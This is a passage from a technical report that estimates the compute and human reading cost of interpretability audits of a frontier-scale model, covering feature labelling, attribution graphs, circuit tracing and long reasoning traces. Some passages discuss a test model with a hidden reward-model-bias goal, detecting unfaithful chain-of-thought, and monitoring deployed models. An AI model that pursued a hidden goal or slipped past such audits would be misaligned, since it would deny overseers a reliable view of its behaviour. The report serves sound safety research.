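A label can fail by missing texts on which the feature fires (poor recall) or by covering texts on which it does not (poor precision). The auditor can check recall with excerpts from the first step. Checking precision takes text that fits the label but leaves the feature inactive, and such text rarely turns up by chance. Suppose a label fits one excerpt in 10,000, and the feature fires on only a few of those. A test with 100 random inactive excerpts then has about a 1 per cent chance of including even one that exposes the mistake. (The numbers are invented.)

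In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that an earlier scoring method could give high scores to overly broad labels. For a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", it gave a high score to a label that covered every use of "stop". They called precision, or how often a feature fires in the text its label describes, "extremely expensive" to evaluate using GPT-4 simulations, and instead used a cheaper method that describes features as short word patterns. They warn that overly broad labels become a more serious problem as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. A larger dictionary may therefore need more testing per feature as well as more labels.

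Detection and fuzzing have made testing cheaper, but they don't fully solve this problem if the inactive excerpts are chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder excerpts from features that point in similar directions, which would supply near misses without a long search.

Cheap tests can also measure the wrong thing. Chen examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels. A rule that ignored the label and accepted any excerpt with a marked centre token had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that had taken the test averaged 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, but the rule still scored 0.880 when the inactive excerpts had marks at random positions.

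Detection gives the scoring model no marks to exploit. On 50 features, Jev's detection accuracy was 0.803 with the right labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones, so its answers depended on the label. An auditor could run the same check on a small sample with very little compute. Chen did not find that the shortcuts changed which features ranked highest, but the test covered only 49 features and one scoring model.

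### The reference model's labels

Suppose that each label takes 5,000 tokens and that the labelling model has 10 billion active parameters. That is enough to write a label and test it on about 15 excerpts at EleutherAI's rate. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, 84 million labels take

$$8.4 \times 10^{7} \times 5{,}000 \times 2 \times 10^{10} \approx 8.4 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or 0.14 per cent of the reference model's training compute. The table varies the assumptions. Its 20,000-token rows allow 3,000 tokens for writing and 17,000 for a full detection test. All the percentages are this report's own calculations.

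| Tokens per label | Labelling model's active parameters | 84 million labels | 1.3 billion labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 0.14% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 100 billion | 1.4% | 22% |
| 20,000 | 10 billion | 0.6% | 9% |
| 20,000 | 70 billion | 3.9% | 63% |

In the first row, labelling takes far less compute than the 1.6 and 105 per cent needed to train the dictionaries. The compute for labelling grows only with the number of features, while the compute for dictionary training also grows with the number of tokens. The sparse version of the reference model, with 20 million features per layer, would need 1.6 billion labels, which would take about 2.7 per cent of training compute under the same assumptions.

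Published prices give similar proportions. If a GPU sustains 4e14 FLOP per second and costs $3 an hour, training the reference model costs about $12.5 million. Testing 1.3 billion labels would cost $7.9 million at EleutherAI's estimate for detection and about $780,000 at Jev's price. Testing the 84 million labels in the smaller example would cost about $490,000 and $49,000, respectively.

### How labelling scales with model size

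Suppose that the number of features per layer and the number of training tokens both grow in proportion to the model's parameters, *N*. If width and depth grow by the same factor, the number of layers rises as *N* to the power 1/3. The number of labels then grows as *N* to the power 4/3, and training compute as *N* squared. With a fixed labelling model,

$$\text{labelling overhead} \propto \frac{N^{4/3}}{N^{2}} = N^{-2/3}$$

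Labelling therefore takes less compute relative to training as models grow. If the labelling model has to grow in proportion to the audited model, the overhead is multiplied by another *N* and rises as *N* to the power 1/3. The table shows both cases for the 5,000-token examples, starting from a labelling model with 10 billion active parameters. The first figure in each cell starts from one million features per layer and the second from 16 million.

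| Audited model | Fixed labelling model | Labelling model grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.14% or 2.2% | 0.14% or 2.2% |
| 10 times larger | 0.03% or 0.5% | 0.3% or 4.8% |
| 100 times larger | 0.006% or 0.1% | 0.6% or 10% |

The overhead would rise if the labelling model grew by more than a factor of about 4.6 for each tenfold increase in the audited model's size. This assumes that training data grows with model size. If every model trained on the same 10 trillion tokens, the overhead would roughly double with each tenfold increase in size, even with a fixed labelling model.

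### Whether abstract features need stronger labelling models

Paulo and colleagues found that larger labelling models wrote better labels, but those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B. Both models' labels were about as good as a person's. This favours keeping the labelling model fixed, but the test used 32-token excerpts, and the researchers expect their method to miss features that depend on longer passages. It would probably miss a feature for a plan that develops over a long conversation, for example. The researchers say that longer excerpts would mean showing the labelling model fewer examples or using a much more powerful and expensive model.

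Testing labels repeatedly may improve them more than using a stronger labelling model. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, used GPT-5 to label features in three models with up to 20 billion parameters, either in a single pass or over several rounds of writing and testing. A language model then wrote new sentences from each label, and the researchers counted how many strongly activated the feature. For GPT-OSS-20B, single-pass labels had a success rate of 26 per cent at layer 3 and 12 per cent at layer 23. Several rounds of testing with the same labelling model raised the rate at layer 23 to 67 per cent.

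The study covered only ten features per layer, and the decline with depth was uneven. Labels for deeper features still predicted activity on existing text nearly as well, and in EleutherAI's tests scores stayed level after the first few layers. The evidence that deeper features need stronger labelling models is weak. There is a better case for testing these features more thoroughly, which is also expensive.

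In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the tokens used to label 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. The SAGE method used about 796,000 tokens per feature, and their own agent, DAFI, used 758,000. At DAFI's rate, a labelling model with 10 billion active parameters would need 21 per cent as much compute as the reference model's training to produce 84 million labels, and 3.4 times as much as that training to produce 1.3 billion (original calculations). A general-purpose coding agent used 13.3 million tokens per feature, but its descriptions of what activates a feature scored only slightly higher than DAFI's, at 94 per cent compared with 91.

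Paulo and colleagues argue that in very capable models, describing what a feature does to the output may be easier than describing what activates it, because a description of the input has to approximate all the computation that leads up to the feature. Liu and colleagues tried a simple method of describing a feature's effect on the output. It used only 4,840 tokens per feature, but it scored 28 per cent on their measure of output descriptions, compared with 67 per cent for DAFI. They also found that a feature's input and output often differ in meaning. For example, one feature responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu. Of 215 features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, 71 per cent had such a mismatch, so a thorough audit might need two descriptions per feature.

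### Labelling on demand

An auditor can avoid most of the labelling compute by labelling only the features that an investigation reaches. Labelling 10,000 features at DAFI's 758,000 tokens each would take about 0.0025 per cent of the reference model's training compute, again with a 10-billion-parameter labelling model. That is less than a fiftieth of the compute needed to write short labels for all 84 million features (an original calculation).

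*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes software that works this way. One agent finds the features that distinguish a category of text, and a second explains only the top-ranked features or those the user asks about. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar process that labels a set of candidate features, discards those that seem unhelpful for understanding behaviour, and groups the rest. Single features were often of little use, even when correctly labelled, so an investigation may have to label whole groups of related features.

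An auditor can find examples for a few features without a full pass over a body of text. Liu and colleagues inserted individual words and word pieces into short templates and recorded which ones activated the feature. This took about 590,000 tokens for one feature, compared with 4.7 million for a pass over their corpus. The pass covers every feature at once, so by simple division it uses fewer tokens once an auditor needs examples for about eight features. The short templates led to slightly worse labels. Both amounts are negligible compared with the reference model's training.

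On-demand labelling suits targeted audits better than comprehensive ones. An auditor cannot search unlabelled features by description, and may miss a dangerous feature that the chosen prompts do not activate. One compromise is to write a short label for every feature and test only the labels the investigation relies on. If each label took 2,500 tokens to write, writing 84 million labels would take about 0.07 per cent of the reference model's training compute, and writing 1.3 billion would take about 1.1 per cent, excluding any testing (original calculations).

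People still have to check some of the results, because language models both write the labels and grade them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work by labelling 16,384 features with three different language models and treating agreement between them as a sign of reliability. This roughly triples the compute for writing labels but helps people decide which features to inspect. Studies of SAEs typically check only about a hundred features by hand, which would be one in 840,000 of the features in the reference model's smaller set of dictionaries.

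## Tracing circuits and the human time to read them

Once the features have labels, an auditor can trace how they shaped a particular answer. Tracing the answer to a short prompt takes very little compute, but a trained person needs an hour or more to read the result.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Anthropic applied to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model at the time. The researchers first replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, so that the prompt passes through features instead of neurons. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of the test cases.

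To make the match exact on one prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and token. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors that normalise the model's activations at their values from the original run.

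After this freezing, the input to each feature is a plain sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here *h* is the total input to feature *t*, *a* is the activation of an earlier node *s*, and *w* is the strength of the connection from *s* to *t* on this prompt. Each term in the sum is one edge of the graph. One backward pass from feature *t* gives all its incoming edges, so the full graph takes one backward pass for every active feature.

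Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of them unimportant. The researchers take the absolute strength of every edge, scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to one, and put the results in a matrix *A*. The total influence of each node on every other is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

because *A* squared covers paths with two steps, *A* cubed covers paths with three, and so on. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

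A person then groups related features. In a prompt about the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated them as one group, or supernode, because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. Finally, researchers test the graph by suppressing or amplifying a group in the original model and checking whether the other groups and the output change as predicted.

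| Step | Work | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Find the active features | One forward pass through the model and the transcoder's encoders | Model size, dictionary size, prompt length |
| Compute the edges | One backward pass per active feature | Model size, active features per token, square of prompt length |
| Prune | A matrix calculation | At least the square of the number of nodes |
| Group and interpret | Human reading | Nodes left after pruning |
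| Test | One forward pass per intervention | Number of claims tested |

Ameisen and colleagues say the backward passes take most of the compute. Extra layers make each pass longer, and also add passes if every layer has its own active features. Dictionary size matters much less, because inactive features need no backward pass.

Suppose that a prompt for the reference model has 50 tokens, with 250 active features per token across all layers. (Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku averaged 235.) The graph then needs 12,500 backward passes. Each takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, since the auditor doesn't need corrections to the weights, for a total of

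$$12{,}500 \times 2 \times 10^{11} \times 50 \approx 1.25 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Each graph takes about one part in 50 million of the model's training compute. At the GPU speed and price assumed earlier, it takes five minutes on one GPU and costs 26 cents. A million graphs would take about 2 per cent of training compute. These figures are this report's own calculations, and they probably overstate the compute because the backward passes skip the MLPs.

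The number of passes and the length of each pass both grow with the length of the prompt, so doubling the prompt quadruples the compute. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output, follow only the most influential nodes, and stop after a chosen number of them.

With short prompts, a fixed set of graphs takes a smaller share of training compute as models grow. By this report's own arithmetic, that share would fall to about a fifth of its current level for a model ten times larger, if the number of active features rises in proportion to the number of layers and training data rises with model size.

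### How other circuit-finding methods scale

The most direct way to find a circuit is to change one connection at a time and measure the effect on the output. Each test takes a forward pass, and two dictionaries of one million features each have a trillion possible connections between them, so testing them all is infeasible. *ADAG* (2026) says researchers turned to gradients because these tests take so much compute. Gradients estimate many effects from a single backward pass.

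Other methods learn a mask, a set of adjustable switches trained to turn off connections while preserving the model's behaviour. Masks have worked on a model with 13 billion parameters. But a mask needs one switch per possible connection, so its size grows with the square of the dictionary size, and training it takes repeated backward passes through the model.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits without backward passes. It runs the model forward once on each example and records the activations. It then uses regression to predict each later component from the earlier ones, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The connections with nonzero weights form the circuit.

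The researchers compared it with two gradient methods on 17 tasks, using small transformers whose true circuits were known. An error is a connection that the method missed or wrongly added.

| Method | Mean errors per circuit | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | About 60 seconds |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
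| The same with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |

CircuitLasso was three times faster than the more accurate gradient method and almost as accurate. However, 81 per cent of its errors were missed connections, and it missed slightly more connections than that gradient method did. An auditor looking for a hidden mechanism would rather rule out a few false connections than miss real ones.

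CircuitLasso does not escape the problem of large dictionaries. To connect two sites with *D* features each, using *M* examples, it takes compute proportional to

$$\frac{M D^2}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}$$

where ε is the error allowed in solving the regression. This is quadratic in dictionary size, as masks are. With a million features per site on the reference model, the weights for one pair of sites would fill 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and with 16 million they would fill 512 terabytes (original calculations). Restricting the regression to features that are active on the task would shrink these numbers.

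The run times on larger models don't include this because they cover only one layer. Yin and colleagues looked for the features that a classifier used to predict people's professions from their biographies, so they could remove those related to gender. CircuitLasso took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M, 47.2 on Gemma 2 2B and 107.4 on Gemma 2 9B. An intervention-based method took seven to eight and a half times as long. With either method, someone still had to read the 41 to 71 selected features and decide which ones were about gender, and the run times don't include that work.

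They traced features from layer to layer only in GPT-2 small, where the regression linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often appeared in the same sentences. Regression can't distinguish such a coincidence from a real mechanism, so an auditor would still have to test the important connections by intervention.

### The early test on Chinchilla

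Before sparse dictionaries were in wide use, researchers at Google DeepMind had already tried circuit analysis on a much larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question. Versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters did about as well as chance, while the largest was right 68 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore could not have studied this ability in a small model instead, and the same may be true of some dangerous abilities.

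The computational part scaled well. A model's final scores are, apart from a scaling factor, a sum of contributions from its attention heads and MLPs, so one forward pass per prompt gave the direct effect of all 5,200 components. The team averaged these effects over 128 prompts and found that 45 components accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. Copying the activations of those 45 from one prompt into another recovered most of the model's performance.

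Working out what the components did was harder. The team studied a group of attention heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. They compressed the signals these heads use to select a letter into three dimensions without harming performance, and guessed that the dimensions encoded an item's position in a list. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect, so the explanation was partly right.

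Seven researchers wrote the study, which partly explains one group of attention heads on one question format. It does not explain how the model determines which answer is correct, and it treats each MLP as a single unit, although an MLP contains many features. Doing similar work by hand for every behaviour in a safety audit would be impractical.

Attribution graphs are much faster, but they miss the mechanism that the Chinchilla team studied. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature was active on the correct option, but not how the model had identified that option. That step depends on the model's attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and therefore does not explain. The researchers found many other prompts where this made the graphs "essentially useless".

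### Hours per graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On those prompts, a trained reader could sometimes see the main mechanisms in under ten minutes, and usually had the overall picture within one or two hours. Testing that picture could take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates slightly more time, a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words.

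If the unsuccessful prompts take as long as the successful ones, each satisfying account takes four to eight hours of reading. At a hypothetical rate of $100 per hour, reading one graph costs $100 to $200, or roughly 400 to 800 times as much as computing it for the reference model. Reading between 63,000 and 125,000 graphs would cost as much as the model's $12.5 million training run. These figures are this report's own calculations. Audit overhead does not include the cost of reading.

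One of the case studies shows why reading a circuit takes hours, as a reader who stopped at the first plausible path would have missed much of the explanation. The researchers examined a model based on the one in Anthropic's practice audit, whose hidden goal was to satisfy the biases of reward models, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for reward-model biases contributed to the answer, as an auditor would expect, but only weakly. Stronger paths led directly from ordinary recipe features to chocolate, so the model had also learned the habit separately from its hidden goal. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

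Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety audits. They think it would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so finding no problems would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

Reading time probably increases with model size, although the evidence is indirect. Haiku's largest transcoder had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's, but nearly twice the reconstruction error (21.7 compared with 11.5 per cent) and more than twice as many active features per token. The extra active features add nodes to read, and the higher error leaves more of the graph unexplained.

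Larger dictionaries can also make the graphs harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A person then has to piece the general concept together by hand. The graphs' predictions of the size of an intervention's effects also became less accurate several layers later, especially with larger dictionaries.

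### Replacing readers with language models

Outside researchers can now work on this bottleneck because Anthropic has released a library for applying its method to open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically but found no method good enough to replace manual grouping. Patel, Zhang and Hu had more success by giving the features' descriptions to a language model (*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, 2026).

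Their software first has GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a pruned graph. The same model then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest to groups in batches of 50, and finally merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. Fully annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours.

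They compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions. It was right 81 to 83 per cent of the time for automatic groups of similar size to the human ones, and 67 per cent of the time for the human groups. This test favours the software, which forms its groups from those same descriptions. In another test, the language model had to pick out the texts that activated a group, and it scored about 82 per cent for both automatic and human groups.

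The software also found the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97 of 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" That is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. On arithmetic, the software's groups were too coarse to show how the model worked. The software also ignores each feature's layer and token and how the features influence one another, all of which a human reader uses.

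The experiment most relevant to an audit is an open-ended search. Patel and colleagues built and annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and reviewed the top 10 by hand. They judged two interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Features for rivers were already active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests the model was planning to name a river. At one to two hours per graph, reading all 1,000 would have taken a person roughly six months to a year.

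Anthropic divided the work between software and people similarly in its audit of Mythos Preview. In both cases, software does most of the reading that people would otherwise do. On the reference model, annotating a million graphs at 60 cents each would cost $600,000, about 5 per cent of the cost of training, while human readers would cost $100 million to $200 million (original calculations). The annotation price comes from a 2-billion-parameter model, so graphs for a frontier model could cost more.

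### Checking what the software finds

Software can do some of the checking without a person and with little compute. Patel and colleagues tested their groups by changing the strength of the one for the intermediate step. Switching it off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made the correct answer more likely. A thousand such tests on a 50-token prompt would take about 1e16 FLOP on the reference model, less than a tenth of the compute for the graph.

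These tests show that a group of features affects the answer, but not that its label is right. Even in simple addition, Anthropic's researchers mislabeled a feature when they relied on text examples alone. They thought it represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Suppressing the feature would probably make the right answer less likely whichever label was correct. They could correct such mistakes by examining each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but no one can list every situation in which a model might deceive someone.

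Reviewing the graphs that the software selects is also affordable. Ten graphs take 10 to 20 hours, or 5 to 10 hours for each interesting one in the Wikipedia search. The harder task is to find out what it wrongly discarded. An auditor could read a random sample of the rejected graphs. If a fraction *p* of them contain a problem, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the auditor needs

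$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To rule out a problem that occurs in one of every 10,000 rejected graphs, a person would have to read about 30,000 graphs, which would cost $3–6 million at the rate assumed above. This assumes that the reader always recognises the problem. If readers understand only a quarter of the graphs, as Lindsey and colleagues did, they would have to read four times as many, and the cost would rise to $12–24 million. That is one to two times the cost of training the reference model (an original calculation, with an invented wage).

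The required sample depends on how rare a problem the auditor wants to rule out, not on the size of the model. Suppose a model ten times larger costs 100 times as much to train. If its graphs take no longer to read, a sample of the same size would cost only 1 to 2 per cent as much as training the model.

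## Long reasoning traces

The tracing costs above are for prompts of about 50 tokens, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. *Trace as State* (2026) tested Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and cut some long traces to their first 50,000 characters, or roughly 12,000 tokens. Traces can also grow during training, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. The examples below assume a trace of 20,000 tokens.

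Long traces are also hard to audit because an attribution graph covers only one pass through the model, which produces a single token and takes all the text written so far as given. If the graph shows that the answer depended on a sentence 3,000 tokens earlier, the auditor needs another graph to find out why the model wrote that sentence. The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, although attention carries information from earlier sentences to later ones. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) argues that single-pass methods are too fine-grained for reasoning models and proposes studying whole sentences instead.

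### The size of the graph

Going from 50 to 20,000 tokens multiplies the number of active features by 400 and the number of possible pairs by 160,000. At 250 active features per token, the reference model would have 5 million active features in one trace. Compute also rises 160,000-fold, since it grows with the square of the length. A complete graph would take 2e22 FLOP, or 0.33 per cent of the model's training compute. It would cost about $42,000, compared with 26 cents for the short prompt, and its edges would fill about 25 terabytes. About 300 such graphs would take as much compute as training did. (These are original calculations.)

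In practice, researchers limit the size of the graphs. The software in *CodeCircuit* (2026) skips prompts longer than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 features per graph, on a model with only 2 billion parameters. With the 8,192-feature cap, a graph for the last token of the 20,000-token trace would cost about $70 on the reference model.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) instead builds one graph for each reasoning step. This does not save much computation if the auditor traces every step. The example has about 700 sentences, assuming 29 tokens per sentence, the average in Bogdan and colleagues' traces. Seven hundred capped graphs could need 5.7 million backward passes, slightly more than the complete graph.

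Memory can run out well before that. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried the step-by-step method on Llama-3.1 8B, using one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The method failed on two of their four datasets. Their own method traces only selected tokens in each sentence. It first discards tokens the model was nearly certain to write, then replaces each remaining candidate and regenerates the rest of the sentence to see how much changes. This reduced the number of traced tokens by 62 to 69 per cent and peak memory by about half, which is useful but small compared with a 160,000-fold increase.

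### Running dictionaries on every token

An auditor who only wants to know which features were active doesn't need a graph. Running the dictionary's encoder on each token is enough, and its cost relative to the model's own forward pass is

$$\frac{\text{encoder compute}}{\text{forward pass}} \approx \frac{\text{features} \times \text{width}}{\text{active parameters}}$$

for each layer. On the reference model, a dictionary of one million features at one layer adds about 11 per cent to the forward pass, and one of 16 million adds about 170 per cent. One million features at all 80 layers add about 860 per cent, so reading the trace takes nearly ten times as much compute as running the model alone. These are original calculations, taking one million as 2^20.

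The compute required grows only in proportion to the length of the trace, which makes it manageable for an audit. If an auditor reads a million traces of 20,000 tokens each, the model's forward passes take 0.07 per cent of training compute. The encoders for all 80 layers add about 0.6 per cent with one million features or 9 per cent with 16 million. Continuous monitoring after release is harder to manage, because the extra 860 per cent would apply to every token the model processes. The 11 per cent for a single layer might be acceptable. OpenAI already monitors the text of all tool-using sessions with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute cost as significant.

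Longer traces also produce more false alarms. Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview flagged transcripts on which a feature's highest activation reached a threshold, and a longer transcript gives a feature more chances to reach it. If 1 per cent of harmless 500-token transcripts reach it, and each stretch of 500 tokens is independent, then a harmless 20,000-token trace reaches it with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

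The auditor would therefore have to calibrate on traces of similar length, or else pay for people and software to review far more of them. (The lengths here are invented.)

### Regenerating the trace

Resampling methods measure how much a sentence matters by having the model regenerate the rest of the trace. Bogdan and colleagues took 20 traces by DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations starting just before it and compared the final answers with those from continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, since a paraphrase would reveal little about the sentence's effect.

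A simpler test is to stop the model after each sentence and force it to answer. But this underrates an early sentence if the answer also depends on a step the model always writes later. Calculations changed the forced answers most, while sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect in resampling. A calculation may have little effect in resampling because the plan had already made it inevitable.

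On average, a continuation is half as long as the trace, so the number of new tokens is approximately

$$\text{continuations per sentence} \times \text{sentences} \times \frac{\text{trace length}}{2}$$

Their average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Resampling all of it takes about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times its length. On the reference model, resampling a 20,000-token trace would take 700 million tokens and 1.4e20 FLOP, which costs about $290. Resampling a thousand such traces would take 2.3 per cent of the model's training compute. These are this report's own calculations, and the dollar figure is probably too low because GPUs are usually less efficient when they generate text one token at a time.

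A hundred continuations may not be enough. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often bring back an idea after a researcher removes it. To measure the effect of removing it completely, the paper uses only continuations in which nothing similar reappears. The more persistent an idea is, the more continuations an auditor has to generate and discard, so a persistent dangerous goal would be among the most expensive things to test this way.

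Resampling also works best when the outcome varies. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. If a model takes a harmful action in every continuation, no single sentence will appear to have caused it.

### Finding the influential passages for less

Several methods estimate a sentence's influence without generating new text. In one test that takes less compute than resampling, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling. The average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because the two tests measure partly different things and resampling is noisy, but it is too weak for an auditor to substitute one test for the other.

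In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove each sentence once, run the model forward over the remaining text, and record the probability it assigns to each later sentence. A linear regression then converts the changes in probability into a score for each pair of sentences. The method needs one forward pass per sentence, so it takes about one-fiftieth of the compute of resampling with 100 continuations. On grade-school mathematics problems, its scores predicted the models' behaviour up to 15 to 30 per cent better than the attention-blocking test. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scores explain only the text the model wrote, and they may understate a sentence's influence if a later sentence repeats it.

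Other methods trace the response back to individual words in the prompt. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that reasoning makes this harder. On a retrieval task, an existing method ranked 26 per cent of the key prompt tokens in its top tenth when Qwen3-8B answered directly, but less than 10 per cent when the model reasoned first. The method gave over 90 per cent of the credit to the reasoning tokens. Integrated gradients, a standard method, can take more than ten hours to explain a response of 5,000 tokens because it handles each token separately.

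FlashTrace, a method from Pan and colleagues, handles a whole passage at once. Attention carries the same information from an earlier token to each later one, with only the attention weight differing, so the software can add up the weights first and do the compute-intensive calculation once. It then traces back from the reasoning tokens that received credit. Pan and colleagues report a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods.

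The newest of these methods compares two runs of the model. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run it once on the original prompt and once with the words of interest masked, keeping the response fixed. Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at a single point, which only approximates the effect of a large change. DeltaTrace uses the slope between the two runs instead. For an activation that changes from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and produces an output that changes from $h_0$ to $h_1$, the slope is

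$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

Multiplying these slopes back through the network gives each word a positive or negative score, and the scores add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability.

DeltaTrace found more of the relevant text than FlashTrace on all six retrieval tasks with Qwen3-8B, by 6 to 24 percentage points. On the hardest task, which asked for eight items at once, the tenth of tokens it ranked highest contained only 14 per cent of the evidence, compared with about 10 per cent for a random choice. DeltaTrace's extra memory grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the compute for attention grows with the square of that number. Attention would add only about 16 per cent to the reference model's forward pass at 20,000 tokens, but at a million tokens it would take about eight times as much compute as the rest of the model (an original calculation that assumes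 full attention in every layer).

The table compares the costs for one 20,000-token trace on the reference model. All figures are this report's own calculations, based on the GPU speed and price assumed earlier.

| Method | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model plus 1 million features at one layer | 4.4e15 | 1 cent | In proportion |
| Model plus 1 million features at all 80 layers | 3.8e16 | 8 cents | In proportion |
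| Removing each sentence once | 2.8e18 | $6 | As the square |
| Resampling, 100 continuations per sentence | 1.4e20 | $290 | As the square |
| Complete attribution graph | 2e22 | $42,000 | As the square |

The methods that remove or resample sentences identify influential text but do not show what the model computed when writing it. In an internal audit, they are mainly useful for choosing the few sentences for which to build a graph.

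### Training dictionaries on reasoning

A dictionary may work poorly on text unlike its training data, and most published dictionaries were trained on short excerpts. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments, including the one on GPT-4. A feature that depends on something the model wrote thousands of tokens earlier could not have occurred in that data.

Dictionaries trained on reasoning models, such as Goodfire's two for DeepSeek R1, are a partial answer. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on one layer of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using 108 million tokens from traces on mathematics problems. It trained a second on the same model's answers without reasoning. Even the reasoning sequences were only 1,024 tokens long, about a quarter of the average trace in *Thought Anchors*.

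Averaging activations over each sentence reduces the amount of training data. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used this method to train dictionaries on six layers of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its 12,102 prompts produced 430,122 sentences, and each sentence could activate only three features. Such a dictionary could help sort sentences into broad types, but averaging would probably hide a dangerous concept that appears in only one word.

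An auditor also has to generate a new model's reasoning traces, since none exist yet. Generating 10 billion tokens with the reference model takes 0.03 per cent of its training compute. The auditor can record activations during generation, so this replaces the compute normally used to record them.

Variety is harder to get with long traces. Ten billion tokens make up 156 million excerpts of 64 tokens, but only 500,000 traces of 20,000. An auditor who kept at most 512 tokens from each trace, as Zhuo and colleagues did with their sequences, would have to generate about 390 billion tokens to keep 10 billion. Generating them would take 1.3 per cent of training compute, nearly as much as the 1.6 per cent needed to train one million features on every layer (original calculations). Keeping more tokens from each trace would reduce the compute needed, but no one seems to have measured how much it would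 harm the dictionary.

### Reading the trace as a guide

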